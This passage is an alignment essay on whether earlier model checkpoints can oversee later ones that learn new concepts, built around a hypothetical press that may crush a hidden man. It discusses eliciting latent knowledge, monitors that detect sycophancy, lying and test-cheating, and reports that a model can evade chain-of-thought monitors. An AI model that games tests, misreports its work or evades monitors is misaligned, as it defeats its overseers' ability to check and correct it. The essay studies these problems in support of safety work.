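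Both problems arise only if somebody can build the probe. McGrath and colleagues could label chess positions because people already had the concepts. An overseer without the concept of a man cannot label boxes as occupied or empty, so it cannot fit a probe to the distinction. Some researchers have looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack, and *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes an attempt to teach some of these concepts to grandmasters.

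A network can also represent a concept without using it. To check for this, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, examined 21 checkpoints of a version of AlphaZero that plays Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. They tested for nine concepts that people teach to new players, such as the bridge, two pieces that the opponent cannot separate because there are two ways to join them. They fitted probes to detect each concept, and set up positions in which the program had to use the concept to win, or had to avoid a wasted move.

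In Hex, the program's play improved before the concepts showed up in a probe. With addition, the order was reversed, and the general method formed before the network could pass its test. The Hex program chooses moves by searching through possible continuations, guided by the network. The concepts seem to have arisen in the search before the network learned to represent them. Training then taught the network to imitate the search. The researchers counted a concept as starting to improve once its score rose 5 per cent above the baseline, and a different threshold might give different dates.

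The Hex result is mildly encouraging for amplification because it shows that a network combined with search can use a concept that probes do not yet find in the network. It also makes it harder to say which concepts an early checkpoint lacks, since that depends on what help, such as search, the checkpoint has.

Suppose the developers at the press examine a series of checkpoints in which M₆ treats occupied and empty boxes alike, and they get these results:

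| Test | First checkpoint to pass |
|---|---|
| A probe detects occupied boxes better than chance | M₇ |
| The probe is right 90 per cent of the time | M₈ |
| Removing the distinction changes the rating the learner predicts | M₉ |
| The learner starts to choose different boxes | M₁₁ |

The last checkpoint from before the learner had the concept could be M₆, M₇, M₈ or M₁₀. M₆ is the safest choice if the new concept may have brought a harmful preference with it, but M₆ needs the most help to understand M₁₁. M₁₀ has most of what it needs to recognise the man, but it may also have most of the harmful preference. No test can remove this trade-off, because the learner acquired the concept gradually.

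### Could the overseer's concepts keep up?

All this would matter less if the learner never had concepts that its overseer lacked. In an online discussion, Steven Byrnes considered a case in which AI systems always have basically the same ontologies, abilities and ways of thinking as their human supervisors, who keep correcting them at every step. He agreed that this would eliminate "sharp left turn" problems as he understands them. The term usually refers to a scenario in which an AI system's abilities suddenly extend to new areas but the methods that kept it safe do not. Byrnes called the assumption dubious, and noted that other problems would remain. For example, the correction method might fail for unrelated reasons, or competing groups might fail to coordinate.

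Another participant suggested thinking about "slack", meaning how far a system can change between checks. Frequent checks leave less slack, and the effects may compound when one learning process builds on another. Byrnes asked what exactly would control the slack in a system such as AlphaZero. This is hard to answer because, in the chess experiments, the same 10,000 steps could cover the adoption of an entire opening repertoire or a minor refinement. A fixed interval between checks therefore does not guarantee a fixed difference in understanding.

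Hubinger's proposal does not require the strict equality that Byrnes described, because amplification may supply the concepts the judge lacks. But if training produces new concepts faster than the judge can acquire them, more frequent checkpoints will not let the judge catch up. They only divide the same amount of new knowledge into smaller pieces, which helps if each piece is easier to learn.

### Learning during deployment

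The proposal also assumes that training ends, so that the model people use is one the judge has inspected. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers models that keep updating their parameters while people use them. Its example is a coding assistant that learns from whether users accept its suggestions. Some users object when it refuses a request, many of them for legitimate reasons, so the assistant gradually learns to refuse less often. After six months, the safety test results no longer describe the model in use. According to the paper, this kind of learning had not yet reached frontier models at scale as of January 2026.

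Giving each customer a copy that keeps learning would multiply the checkpoints to inspect. If 1,000 customers each had a copy that updated once a day, developers would have 365,000 new versions a year, and each copy could acquire different concepts from its own customer. Returning a copy to an earlier checkpoint would also erase anything useful it had learned since.

The essay suggests limiting how far a model may drift from the version that evaluators tested, and evaluating it again if it exceeds the limit. How well this works depends on how developers measure drift. Three directions of change were enough for an induction head, so a limit on the total change in the parameters could miss a new concept while being triggered by thousands of harmless adjustments. Another suggestion is to keep detailed logs of what each model learned from. If a copy at the press began to favour certain boxes,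 the logs could help developers find the experiences that caused it.

The essay also proposes checking, after every batch of updates if needed, that the mechanisms behind safe behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, are still in place. These checks might detect damage before it affected behaviour, but they cover only mechanisms that people have already identified. A learner could keep all of those mechanisms and still acquire the concept of a man and a reason to prefer his box.

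A model can learn something new even while its parameters stay fixed. Olsson and colleagues warn that in-context learning makes it harder to predict how a model will behave after reading a long text. Suppose the learner at the press receives a year of maintenance records and works out from the stains and repairs that some boxes contain something unlike cardboard. It can use that distinction for the rest of the task, but its parameters don't change, so comparing checkpoints would reveal nothing. An overseer would have to read the same records and examine the learner's internal activity while it was working.

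## Whether the earlier judge can be taught the new concept

Suppose the developers at the press save M₆, which treats occupied and empty boxes alike, and ask it to judge M₁₁, which has learned to tell them apart. They can give M₆ more time to reason and thousands of copies of itself to consult, but M₁₁ acquired the distinction through gradient descent, not by reasoning. The proposal therefore depends on whether explicit reasoning can recover a distinction that another model draws intuitively.

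### The Ramanujan objection

Alex Zhu raised this doubt in a 2019 post, *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* HCH stands for "Humans Consulting HCH", an idealised form of amplification in which a person can question copies of themselves, who can consult further copies in turn. Srinivasa Ramanujan was an Indian mathematician famous for reaching answers in sudden flashes, and mathematicians have since proved nearly all of the roughly 3,900 results he compiled. Zhu agreed that explicit, step-by-step reasoning is enough to check these results, but saw no reason to think it could reproduce the intuition that led Ramanujan to them. If it can't, HCH lacks ascription universality, because we would sometimes trust a program with Ramanujan's intuition over HCH.

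The post describes a puzzle about a street of houses numbered 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500. The house numbers to the left of house x add up to the same total as those to its right. Ramanujan replied with a continued fraction, a fraction whose denominator contains another fraction and so on, which solved the whole class of such problems. He told his astonished friend that he had known at once that the answer was a continued fraction, then asked himself which one, and it came to him.

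In this case explicit reasoning can catch up. The two totals are equal when

x(x − 1)/2 = n(n + 1)/2 − x(x + 1)/2,

which simplifies to 2x² = n(n + 1), and then to

(2n + 1)² − 8x² = 1.

This is a form of Pell's equation, which mathematicians routinely solve with continued fractions. Since 577² − 8 × 204² = 1, the street has 288 houses and x is 204. A commenter on *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* argues that an experienced mathematician could spot this within a minute, so the flash was less mysterious than it sounds. The commenter also cites Bruce Berndt, who proved all 3,542 theorems in Ramanujan's early notebooks and is convinced that Ramanujan worked out every step.

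Ramanujan may therefore be a poor example of pure intuition. A neural network is a better example because there is no written record of its work. To match the network, an overseer might have to work out how it reaches its answers and then reason in the same way.

Another commenter doubted that this would take a practical amount of computation. Christiano had assumed that if HCH could simulate a computation in N steps, it could learn all the knowledge the computation contained in kN steps, for some modest number k. But if understanding takes N² steps, a computation of a million steps takes a trillion to understand.

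The same commenter noted that an overseer that understood everything gradient descent was doing would in effect be programming the model by hand, in tiny steps, and might as well use a faster way to write programs. But the overseer may need to understand less than that if it only has to rule out harm.

An overseer can also use an intuition it cannot explain if it can test whether the intuition is reliable. Suppose M₁₁ marks certain boxes, and people who open a sample of the marked ones keep finding the same kind of contents. M₆ could then rely on the marks without knowing how M₁₁ chose the boxes. This is risky if M₁₁ answers correctly on questions people can check in order to be trusted on questions they can't.

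### Rediscovery, teaching and translation

M₆ could rediscover the concept of a man by studying stains, weights and sounds, or someone who already has the concept could teach it with examples. Someone could also translate into terms M₆ already understands only those few facts M₁₁ knows that would change M₆'s verdict. A doctor does this when she tells a patient that a treatment will cause a week of pain. The patient can then refuse the treatment without learning anything about inflammation.

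Rediscovering a concept may be much more expensive than learning it the first time, as Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) argue in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They compare a future version of AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, with a model that can also explain why a protein folds as it does. The explaining model could easily be much more expensive to train, so people might end up with excellent predictions about biology and little understanding of how the predictions work.

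Translation requires less of the judge, but the judge has to understand its words. Translation also requires a translator that gives correct answers when nobody can check them, which is the problem the ARC report tries to solve.

### The guarded diamond

Christiano and colleagues imagine a vault that protects a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's many sensors and machines, and a camera shows the room. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions. The system then picks a sequence whose forecast looks good to people. The forecast may look good because the diamond is safe, or because a thief has replaced the diamond with a convincing fake or tampered with the camera.

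The predictor must in some sense represent the theft, because it correctly forecasts a picture that depends on the theft. The researchers therefore add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People train the reporter on simple cases where they are sure of the answer, and hope it will also answer correctly in cases they cannot judge.

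Two different reporters would pass this training. A direct translator finds where the predictor represents the diamond and converts that representation into an answer. A human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video and gives that as the answer.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
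|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Empty stand | No | No |
| A thief swaps it for a perfect fake | Diamond | No | Yes |

The training data contain only cases like the first two rows, so the translator and the human simulator have the same training error when the labels are correct. When some labels are wrong, the simulator has the lower error. If people mislabel 50 of 10,000 examples, a perfect simulator reproduces the mistakes and matches all 10,000 labels, while a perfect translator matches only 9,950.

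### Better data

The researchers then test ways to create examples on which the two reporters differ. In one, a person operates the vault and tries to fool another who is watching. The operator knows what really happened and supplies the correct label. Suppose the camera has 100 weaknesses that people could think of. The operator exploits number 9, but the observer considers only numbers 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong, so a reporter that copies the observer gets the answer wrong.

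A reporter that simulates a person who checks all 100 weaknesses still answers correctly. It will fail later if the AI system uses a fact about transistors that no person knows.

The next idea is to use AI assistants to improve human understanding, which is the same idea as amplification. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the assistants are honest and do their best. Even so, if gradient descent can learn some things with fewer resources than assisted research needs, the assistants will run out of resources before people understand everything the predictor has learned. A reporter that simulates a person with all this help then passes every test but fails on whatever people still don't understand.

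People could instead use an automated search to find the model of the world that makes the best predictions, then adopt that model. The report calls this imitative generalization. It might give people the predictor's knowledge, but the best model might not contain anything corresponding to a diamond. People could then forecast the video extremely well and still be unable to tell where the diamond was. This problem, called ontology mismatch, defeats the method because it relies on those people to label the examples.

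The researchers do not think this is hopeless. They compare it to receiving the complete program that simulates our universe and a display that shows us walking around. It might take civilisation tens of thousands of years to discover the program's rules, but only a few years to recognise which parts correspond to people and tables. However, they had no procedure for reliably finding such a correspondence in an arbitrary model.

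### Penalties for the wrong reporter

If the data can't separate the reporters, the training method might prefer one for another reason. For example, developers could penalise complexity, so that training minimises

error + λC,

where C measures how complicated the reporter is and λ sets the size of the penalty. When both reporters have zero error, the simpler one wins.

Suppose a human simulator has a complexity of 100, because it contains a full model of how a person thinks about vaults. If the predictor keeps a list of what is at each position in the room, the translator only has to search the list for the diamond and might have a complexity of 10. If the predictor works with atoms or fields, the translator needs a long procedure for recognising a diamond in them, and its complexity might be 1,000. The simulator's complexity stays at 100, since it depends on the person's model of the world.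 The complexity penalty therefore selects the translator when the predictor's ontology is close to the person's and the simulator when it is far from it.

Christiano and colleagues consider a penalty on computing time more promising. A translator can reuse what the predictor has already worked out about what happened, while a simulator has to work out what a person would conclude. But the simulator may be quicker if the human reasoning is easy enough and the predictor is large enough. The researchers could not rule out that some set of training examples is hard enough to give the translator a lasting advantage.

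Another penalty would apply to a reporter that relies on the final picture, since the truth about the diamond should be available earlier in the predictor's calculations. This can fail when a thief first rigs the camera and only later decides whether to steal. Once the camera is rigged, a reporter can predict that people will believe the diamond is safe and answer "yes" before the predictor has worked out whether the theft happens.

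People could also compare the reporter's answers across similar cases. If it mentions tampering when the tampering is obvious but not in a nearly identical case where it is hidden, it is probably simulating a person. But a more elaborate bad reporter could account for this comparison and keep its answers consistent.

These arguments cover ways training could go wrong, but not how often it would. The researchers reject a method after one plausible counterexample because they want something that works however capable the model becomes. A method that fails in their worst case might still work on many real models.

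### What translation would do at the press

Suppose the overseer knows what a man is but cannot see into the boxes, and M₁₁ recognises occupied boxes from a complicated pattern of echoes. The overseer asks, "Is there a man in this box?" A direct translator converts the echo pattern into "yes", and the overseer forbids the crushing without needing to understand the echoes. A human simulator says "no" whenever a person looking at the closed box would think it empty, so the overseer allows the crushing and the man dies. The overseer is then more confident in its mistake than it was before asking.

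The overseer that knows only boxes gets much less from a perfect translator. It can ask whether the box is heavy or damp and get true answers, but none of its questions is about the man. Christiano and colleagues address only what they call the narrow problem, in which the question is about something concrete that people easily understand. Their overseer lacks a fact, which is hard to extract because the learner's ontology differs from the overseer's.

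This limit may be less severe than it sounds, because translation can reveal familiar harms with unfamiliar causes. A learner might find a poison that works by a mechanism nobody has imagined, but people can still ask whether anyone will die. But if the harm itself is unfamiliar, as the man's death is to the overseer of boxes, somebody has to acquire the concept before anyone can ask about it.

### Lessons for an earlier AlphaZero

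The experiment closest to the checkpoint proposal comes from chess. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues taught new concepts to an earlier checkpoint of AlphaZero and then to grandmasters (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025).

They began by looking for concepts that nobody had named. AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations. If it prefers one continuation because of some concept, its internal activity should show more of that concept along the chosen continuation than along a rejected one. The researchers therefore searched for a list of numbers v, with as few large entries as possible, such that

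v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ

at every step t, where z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the network's activity along the chosen and rejected continuations. (For a concept that AlphaZero tries to avoid, the inequality is reversed.) They then collected other positions in which the same v fitted AlphaZero's choice, to serve as examples of the concept.

For each candidate concept, the student was the latest AlphaZero checkpoint that agreed with the finished network's preferred move in fewer than 20 per cent of the examples. The researchers trained the student to match the finished network's move probabilities on some of the examples and tested it on the rest. In the cases they show, 50 passes through a small set of examples brought the student to a level that would otherwise have taken 10,000 to 250,000 more iterations of self-play training. Training on random positions from AlphaZero's games helped much less, so the student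 was learning more than how to copy a stronger player.

The checkpoint probably lacked the concept at the start, or at least did not use it to choose moves. The experiment is therefore evidence that an earlier checkpoint can learn a concept from examples with far less compute than repeating the original training would take. It does not measure what share of a model's concepts can be taught. Selecting for teachability removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates, and many of those were probably familiar, useless or specific to one position. A novelty test, which checked whether AlphaZero's games captured the concept better than human games did, removed 27.1 per cent of the remainder, so about 17 of every 1,000 candidates would survive both.

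The teaching method would be dangerous at the press because the student learned by copying the teacher's choices, and M₁₁ chooses to crush occupied boxes. If M₁₁ also prefers occupied boxes, M₆ could learn that preference along with the concept of a man, and it would no longer be a judge from before the flaw. The overseer's ratings don't provide a separate check on M₁₁ the way the result of a game does on a chess teacher.

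Developers could try to teach the distinction without the choices, for instance by showing M₆ pairs of boxes to which M₁₁ responds differently and training it to predict which is which. M₆ would then have learned that M₁₁ distinguishes two kinds of box, but not why the difference matters. This training would also change M₆'s parameters, so the developers would have to inspect the new version before trusting it.

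### Lessons for grandmasters

The human students were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each solved puzzles for three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's answers to the same puzzles, and then tried new puzzles. The researchers gave them no names or explanations for the concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before the lesson | Solved after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
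| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the players went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles (25 per cent) to 24 of 51 (47 per cent). Performance rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Been Kim, one of the researchers, points out in her talk *Alignment and Interpretability* that coaches can spend months teaching players at this level one new thing.

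Schut and colleagues call the result a proof of concept. Each player saw only four puzzles per concept in each test, and the puzzles may have differed in difficulty. The lessons may also have encouraged the players to look for strange moves in general. The study cannot separate that effect from learning a particular concept because, unlike the checkpoint, the grandmasters had no comparison group trained on ordinary AlphaZero positions.

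The players could see the whole board, so what they lacked was closer to a concept than to a fact. But the ideas often combined familiar elements in unfamiliar ways. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to provoke a small weakness in the opponent's pawns, which later makes it worthwhile to give up the queen for a bishop and a knight. Grandmasters know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but they rarely give up a queen for a long-term advantage. Someone who didn't know what a piece or a move was would have needed far more than four examples.

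The study's 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, describes a lesson that failed. AlphaZero advanced a pawn instead of recovering lost material because it judged that an opposing rook would end up badly placed. The grandmaster considered the same move but rejected it, thinking the rook would let the opponent keep the extra material. After the lesson, players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose another. A judge could likewise learn to notice a new feature of an action and still give it too little weight.

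### Can the learner do better than its supervisor?

If teaching the judge is difficult, a learner might still learn the right thing from an ignorant judge's labels. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in 2023, in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They trained a small model on a task, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels. They measured success as the share of the gap between the models that the larger one recovered:

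(accuracy with weak labels − weak model's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − weak model's accuracy).

If the weak model scores 60 per cent, and the strong model scores 90 when trained on correct labels and 75 when trained on the weak model's labels, the strong model has recovered half the gap. The strong models consistently outperformed their supervisors. With a training method that reinforced the strong model's confident answers, GPT-4 supervised by a model of about GPT-2's level came close to GPT-3.5's performance on language tasks. The results were much weaker for predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer.

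These models are now old, but the experiment shows that a weak judge's labels only have to point towards something the stronger model already understands. The weak model may have lacked some of the stronger one's concepts, but the experiment measured only how often the weak model was wrong. At the press, M₆'s labels are wrong for every occupied box, so a learner that spared the man would need some other reason. Burns and colleagues acknowledged that more capable future models might copy their supervisors' mistakes more easily.

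Later researchers have also used weaker models to monitor stronger agents. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) cites two 2025 studies that found monitors become less reliable when agents know they are being monitored.

### Models that read another model's activity

An overseer can also train an activation oracle, a model that receives numbers recorded inside the learner and answers questions about them in ordinary language. The oracle is usually a copy of the learner with a small set of added parameters. The one tested in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* was trained to predict another model's behaviour and to reconstruct the text that model had read.

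Both training tasks have answers that people can check, so an oracle can learn from them to supply missing facts in familiar terms. The tasks do not test whether it can describe a distinction that nobody has a word for. It might label M₁₁'s response to occupied boxes "heavy box" because that is the nearest phrase in its training data. Activation oracles already tend to confabulate, giving plausible answers that the activity does not support.

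The same paper describes a different kind of judge, called an observer. It is a new role added to the language model Qwen3.6-27B, alongside the user and the assistant. Anyone can pause a conversation and ask the observer what the assistant has done or will do, and the assistant never sees the exchange. The observer runs on the same parameters as the assistant and has access to the calculations that produced the assistant's answers.

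In the first stage of training, the observer predicted facts about the assistant's future answers. The researchers checked these predictions against five real answers. The observer also explained behaviour caused by hidden instructions, such as talking like a pirate. In the second stage, it learned to reason about harder questions, including how the assistant would respond if part of the prompt changed. Throughout, the researchers used extra training to keep the assistant's behaviour close to the original.

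They then tested whether the observer could detect misconduct in five kinds of situation it had not been trained on. These included changing an ethical judgement to please the user, giving false answers under pressure, cheating on programming tests and claiming to have run code that never ran. The score is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen bad case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one, so random guessing scores 0.5.

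| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Observer | 0.907 |
| Same training given to the assistant itself | 0.877 |
| Assistant trained to be honest in general | 0.864 |
| More capable outside model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| Activation oracle | 0.796 |
| Asking the original assistant | 0.776 |
| Inkling-Small, a larger outside model, trained on the observer's data | 0.684 |
| Nemotron 3 Super, also larger, trained on the observer's data | 0.647 |

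The large outside models did much worse than the observer after training on the same questions. This suggests that sharing the assistant's parameters gives the observer information that size and training data do not replace. But both trained outside models also did worse than one that simply read the transcripts, so some of the gap may come from the choice of models or from how well the training worked.

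The result partly supports Hubinger's proposal, because it favors choosing a judge closely related to the learner. But the observer's advantage comes from being almost the same model as the assistant, whereas an earlier checkpoint is useful because it differs from the learner. In the main test, the observer was slightly newer than its subject, since the transcripts came from Qwen3.6-27B as it was before the observer training. The researchers did not test an observer that was thousands of steps out of date.

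An observer and an assistant that share a model can also share a flaw. The researchers found that training the observer changed the assistant, and asking the assistant directly scored 0.892 after that training, up from 0.776. They think the assistant could plausibly influence the observer too, so a misaligned assistant might corrupt its observer. They also advise against training the assistant on the observer's reports, because it could learn to evade the observer.

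All these tests concern missing facts. The judges know what flattery, lying and cheating are, but they may not know what the assistant would have answered without the pressure. At the press, an observer that shared M₁₁'s parameters would also have its concept of a man, making it a promising source of the missing information. But its training would reward only answers that someone could check, and nobody who lacked the concept would think to ask about the man or know how to grade the reply.

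The study used one model and did not include models with implanted hidden aims. The cheating test had only 40 examples. When the observer reasoned before answering, its score fell to 0.823, about the same as an outside monitor's 0.822, although the two scoring methods are not directly comparable. It is unclear whether the observer reads the assistant's internal state or has learned to predict its behaviour.

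### Written reasoning as evidence

Many language models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A judge can read it for the facts behind an action. If M₁₁ writes "there is a man in box 41", a judge that knows what a man is has the information it needs without studying M₁₁'s parameters.

This source of evidence has become less dependable. In its September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI concluded that models of this class could evade its chain-of-thought monitors under adversarial conditions. Most of the evidence for this comes from tests in which researchers told the model to evade the monitors. OpenAI had seen no sign of the model encoding hidden reasoning in ordinary text, which suggests that evasion may mostly be possible on tasks that need little reasoning. In OpenAI's overall alignment tests, Astra was less likely than the earlier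 GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions.

Astra behaved better on those tests but was harder to check. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes OpenAI's finding that Astra was significantly less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol across most lengths of output. It also quotes Tomek Korbak, of OpenAI's technical staff, as saying that chain-of-thought monitoring "has no good substitute now". OpenAI says preserving it is a core goal of its research.

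Astra's design may add to the difficulty. Fortune (2026) reports that the model uses recurrent depth, in which a network passes its internal activity through the same layers repeatedly. This lets it do more work before it writes anything, so part of its reasoning never appears in natural language. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues said that the first press report about this caused undue alarm and that the company had placed limits on the design.

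A judge can therefore still treat an admission in the written reasoning as strong evidence of a problem. A chain of thought with no such admission is weaker evidence that an action is safe, especially if the task is easy enough to do without writing much down or if training has rewarded reasoning that looks innocent.

Reading M₁₁'s reasoning also helps M₆ only where M₆ can understand it. If M₁₁ calls occupied boxes "type 2", M₆ could ask for examples and perhaps learn to recognise them. But if M₁₁ crushes every box out of habit, the man doesn't affect its decision, and it can explain its reasons completely and accurately without mentioning him.

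## Whose verdict should stand once the concept is learned

Suppose the developers ask both M₆ and M₁₁ to judge the crushing of box 41. M₆ approves, because it treats occupied and empty boxes alike. M₁₁ condemns it, because there is a man inside. M₁₁ might still crush occupied boxes when it runs the press, since its ratings reward that, but the developers now need a rule for handling its objection. They would need the same rule if they taught the concept to a copy of M₆ and the copy rejected what the original approved.

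### Four rules for a disagreement

The developers could let the earlier verdict stand, let the later one stand, allow either judge to veto the action, or hold the action back until somebody explains the disagreement. In the box 41 case, the man dies only if the earlier verdict stands. But the developers have to choose a rule before they know which judge is right, and a new concept can also make a harmful action look acceptable.

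In a second hypothetical plant, the earlier judge knows what a man is and condemns crushing one. Men who are awake bang on the walls, and the noise lowers the learner's ratings. The later model learns to tell sleeping men from waking ones and comes to approve of crushing the sleeping men. The distinction it has learned is real, but it doesn't make killing a sleeping man any less terrible.

At a third plant, the earlier judge mistakes shop mannequins for men and condemns crushing them. The later model can tell the difference and approves, this time correctly.

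| Rule | Man the earlier judge cannot recognise | Sleeping man | Mannequin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier verdict stands | Dies | Lives | Box wasted |
| Later verdict stands | Lives | Dies | Box crushed |
| Either may veto | Lives | Lives | Box wasted |
| Wait for an explanation | Lives during the wait | Lives during the wait | Box delayed |

The earlier judge cannot distinguish the sleeping man from the mannequin based only on its disagreement with a more capable model. In both cases, the judge detects the shape of a man and the more capable model approves crushing it.

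The later model has more information, but training may also have changed its preferences, and an overseer cannot tell from its verdict which of these made it disagree with the earlier judge. The earlier judge predates any change in preferences. That is a good reason to trust it about the sleeping man, since nothing the later model has learned about sleep is a reason to care less whether he dies. But it gives little reason to trust M₆ about box 41, where the judges disagree because only one of them has information about what is inside.

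M₆'s approval of box 41 is no evidence that the box is empty, because M₆ would approve either way. Even an unreliable objection is better evidence. Suppose one box in 5,000 holds a man, so that crushing an unexamined box is worth 0.8 on average. The later model condemns 95 per cent of occupied boxes and 1 per cent of empty ones. The chance that a condemned box holds a man is then

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.01 × 4,999) ≈ 1.9 per cent,

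and crushing it is worth about 1 − 1,000 × 0.019 = −18. The developers should leave the box alone, even though about 98 per cent of the boxes the later model condemns are empty.

A veto protects both men but also blocks crushing the mannequins. With the same proportions of men and mannequins as before, the veto averages 0.898 per box, while following a sound later model averages 0.998. If q is the probability that training has corrupted the later model so that it approves of crushing men too, following it averages 0.998 − 1.998q, which beats the veto only if q is below about 5 per cent.

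The veto blocks more harmless actions as the number of judges grows. If 20 checkpoints each had a veto, and each independently rejected 5 per cent of harmless actions, only about 36 per cent of harmless actions would go ahead. The veto also gives no protection when every judge approves a harmful action, and it relies on doing nothing being safe.

Waiting for an explanation blocks an action as a veto does, but the block can end. In *Which of these five AI alignment research projects ideas are no good?*, a forum exchange, one participant considers a person who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The participant would point out the inconsistency and ask the person to resolve it rather than work around it. At the third plant, somebody could open the box and find the mannequin. At the second, anyone told that the man is asleep would reject the crushing.

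The rule depends on people accepting good explanations. A corrupted later model could produce a false one, such as that the sleeping man is a mannequin, so the developers need evidence that doesn't come from either judge. Whoever decides must also be able to understand the explanation. If nobody at the first plant can understand what a man is, the decision on box 41 may be delayed indefinitely, or until someone loses patience.

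### Childbed fever in Vienna

Doctors had a disagreement of this kind before anyone had shown that germs cause disease. In the 1840s, the Vienna General Hospital had two maternity clinics. One trained medical students, who, like their teachers, often came there straight from dissecting corpses. The other trained midwives, who did no dissections. According to Ignaz Semmelweis's 1861 book on childbed fever, 459 of 4,010 mothers (11.4 per cent) died at the doctors' clinic in 1846, compared with 2.8 per cent at the midwives' clinic.

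In 1847 a colleague of Semmelweis died of a similar illness after a student's scalpel cut him during an autopsy. Semmelweis, a doctor at the clinic, concluded that he and the others were carrying matter from the corpses to the mothers on their hands. He made everyone wash their hands in a chlorine solution, and in 1848 only 45 of 3,556 mothers (1.3 per cent) died.

If the earlier verdict had stood, doctors would have gone on examining mothers as before, and many did elsewhere. Following the later verdict saved lives. Giving each side a veto would have failed, because Semmelweis would have forbidden examinations without the chlorine wash and his critics could have forbidden the wash, leaving doctors unable to examine anyone. The mothers would still have given birth, and some would have had no help unless the midwives could take all of them.

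Waiting for a full explanation would also have been deadly. Semmelweis blamed decaying matter in general, and Louis Pasteur didn't describe the bacteria he had found in patients with the disease until 1879. But the numbers were a good enough reason to wash hands long before anybody understood why it worked.

The same hospital also provides a rough example of the reverse. In Semmelweis's tables, the maternal death rate was a little over 1 per cent in the decades before 1823, when the hospital began dissecting the dead to study disease, and about 5 per cent in the ten years afterwards. Doctors had learned to trace illness to damage in particular organs, which made it seem wise to dissect corpses in the morning before attending births. An older doctor who kept to the old routine would have harmed fewer mothers, though not because he understood the danger.

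The later verdict was therefore wrong about dissection in the 1820s and right about washing in 1847. In the washing case, it helped that everyone could recognise and count dead mothers. Both sides also wanted the mothers to live, so a doctor who began to wash had the same goal as before and had only changed his mind about what his hands were doing. The overseer that knows only boxes could not check a verdict this way, because it has no count of dead men.

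### Separating the verdict from the values behind it

A verdict is a judgement of one action, based on what the judge believes the action will do. A value is how much the judge cares about an outcome. If M₆ knows what a man is but cannot detect one in a closed box, its approval of flattening box 41 means that it wants cardboard flattened and believes nobody is inside. Once it learns that a man is inside, that approval no longer applies, but its concern for men still does.

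*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Abbeel and colleagues, 2017) takes a similar approach to the rewards that designers write for AI agents. A reward that works well on familiar terrain may lead an agent to do something harmful on a new type. The agent in the paper therefore treats the reward as evidence of what the designer wanted, and interprets it in light of the environment the designer had in mind. If it is still unsure what the designer wanted, it plans cautiously.

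Stuart Armstrong, an alignment researcher, applies the idea to people's individual preferences. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's Research Agenda v0.9* explains that each of his "partial preferences" is a simple comparison, such as "A is better than B", along with the model of the world the person was using when making it. M₆'s approval would then be "crushing box 41 is better than leaving it, in a world where boxes hold only packing".

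The developers could therefore take the facts from the later model and the values from the earlier judge:

value of action a = Σ P_later(s | a) × U_earlier(s).

For each possible outcome s, the later model estimates the probability that action a leads to it, and the earlier judge scores how good or bad it would be. The developers multiply each probability by its score and add up the results. At the second plant, the later model predicts that the sleeping man will die and the earlier judge scores that outcome −999, so the man lives. At the third, the later model predicts that nobody will die, and the crushing scores +1. If M₆ has the concept of a man, the same method saves the man in box 41.

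This gets all three cases right only if the later model gives honest predictions in terms the earlier judge understands. If it described the sleeping man as a mannequin, the man would still die. Getting honest predictions in those terms was already hard when the overseer lacked only a fact.

The method also works only if the earlier judge can assign a value to the outcome. The overseer that knows only boxes can't assign one to a man's death. We may believe it would object if it knew about him, but the only direct test is to teach it what a man is, and the teaching might change its values. The developers could teach several copies in different ways and see whether they all object. If the copies disagreed, at least some of the difference would come from the teaching.

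### Carrying a goal into a new ontology

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, looked for a way to extend values without asking anyone. He considered an agent whose utility function, a rule that assigns a number to each state of the world, uses an ontology that the agent then replaces. For example, an agent might have the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If it adopts a quantum description of the world in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it no longer knows how to apply its goal. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

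Defining the agent's goal by what it perceives would avoid the crisis, since its sensors stay the same. De Blanc rejects this because people care about changes in the world, and an agent whose goal depends only on a signal may manipulate that signal.

He instead looks for a map φ from each state in the new ontology O₁ to states in the old one, O₀. If U is the old utility function, the new one gives each new state s the value U(φ(s)), so the agent values a new state as much as the old states it corresponds to. The map can be uncertain, assigning a new state partly to one old state and partly to another.

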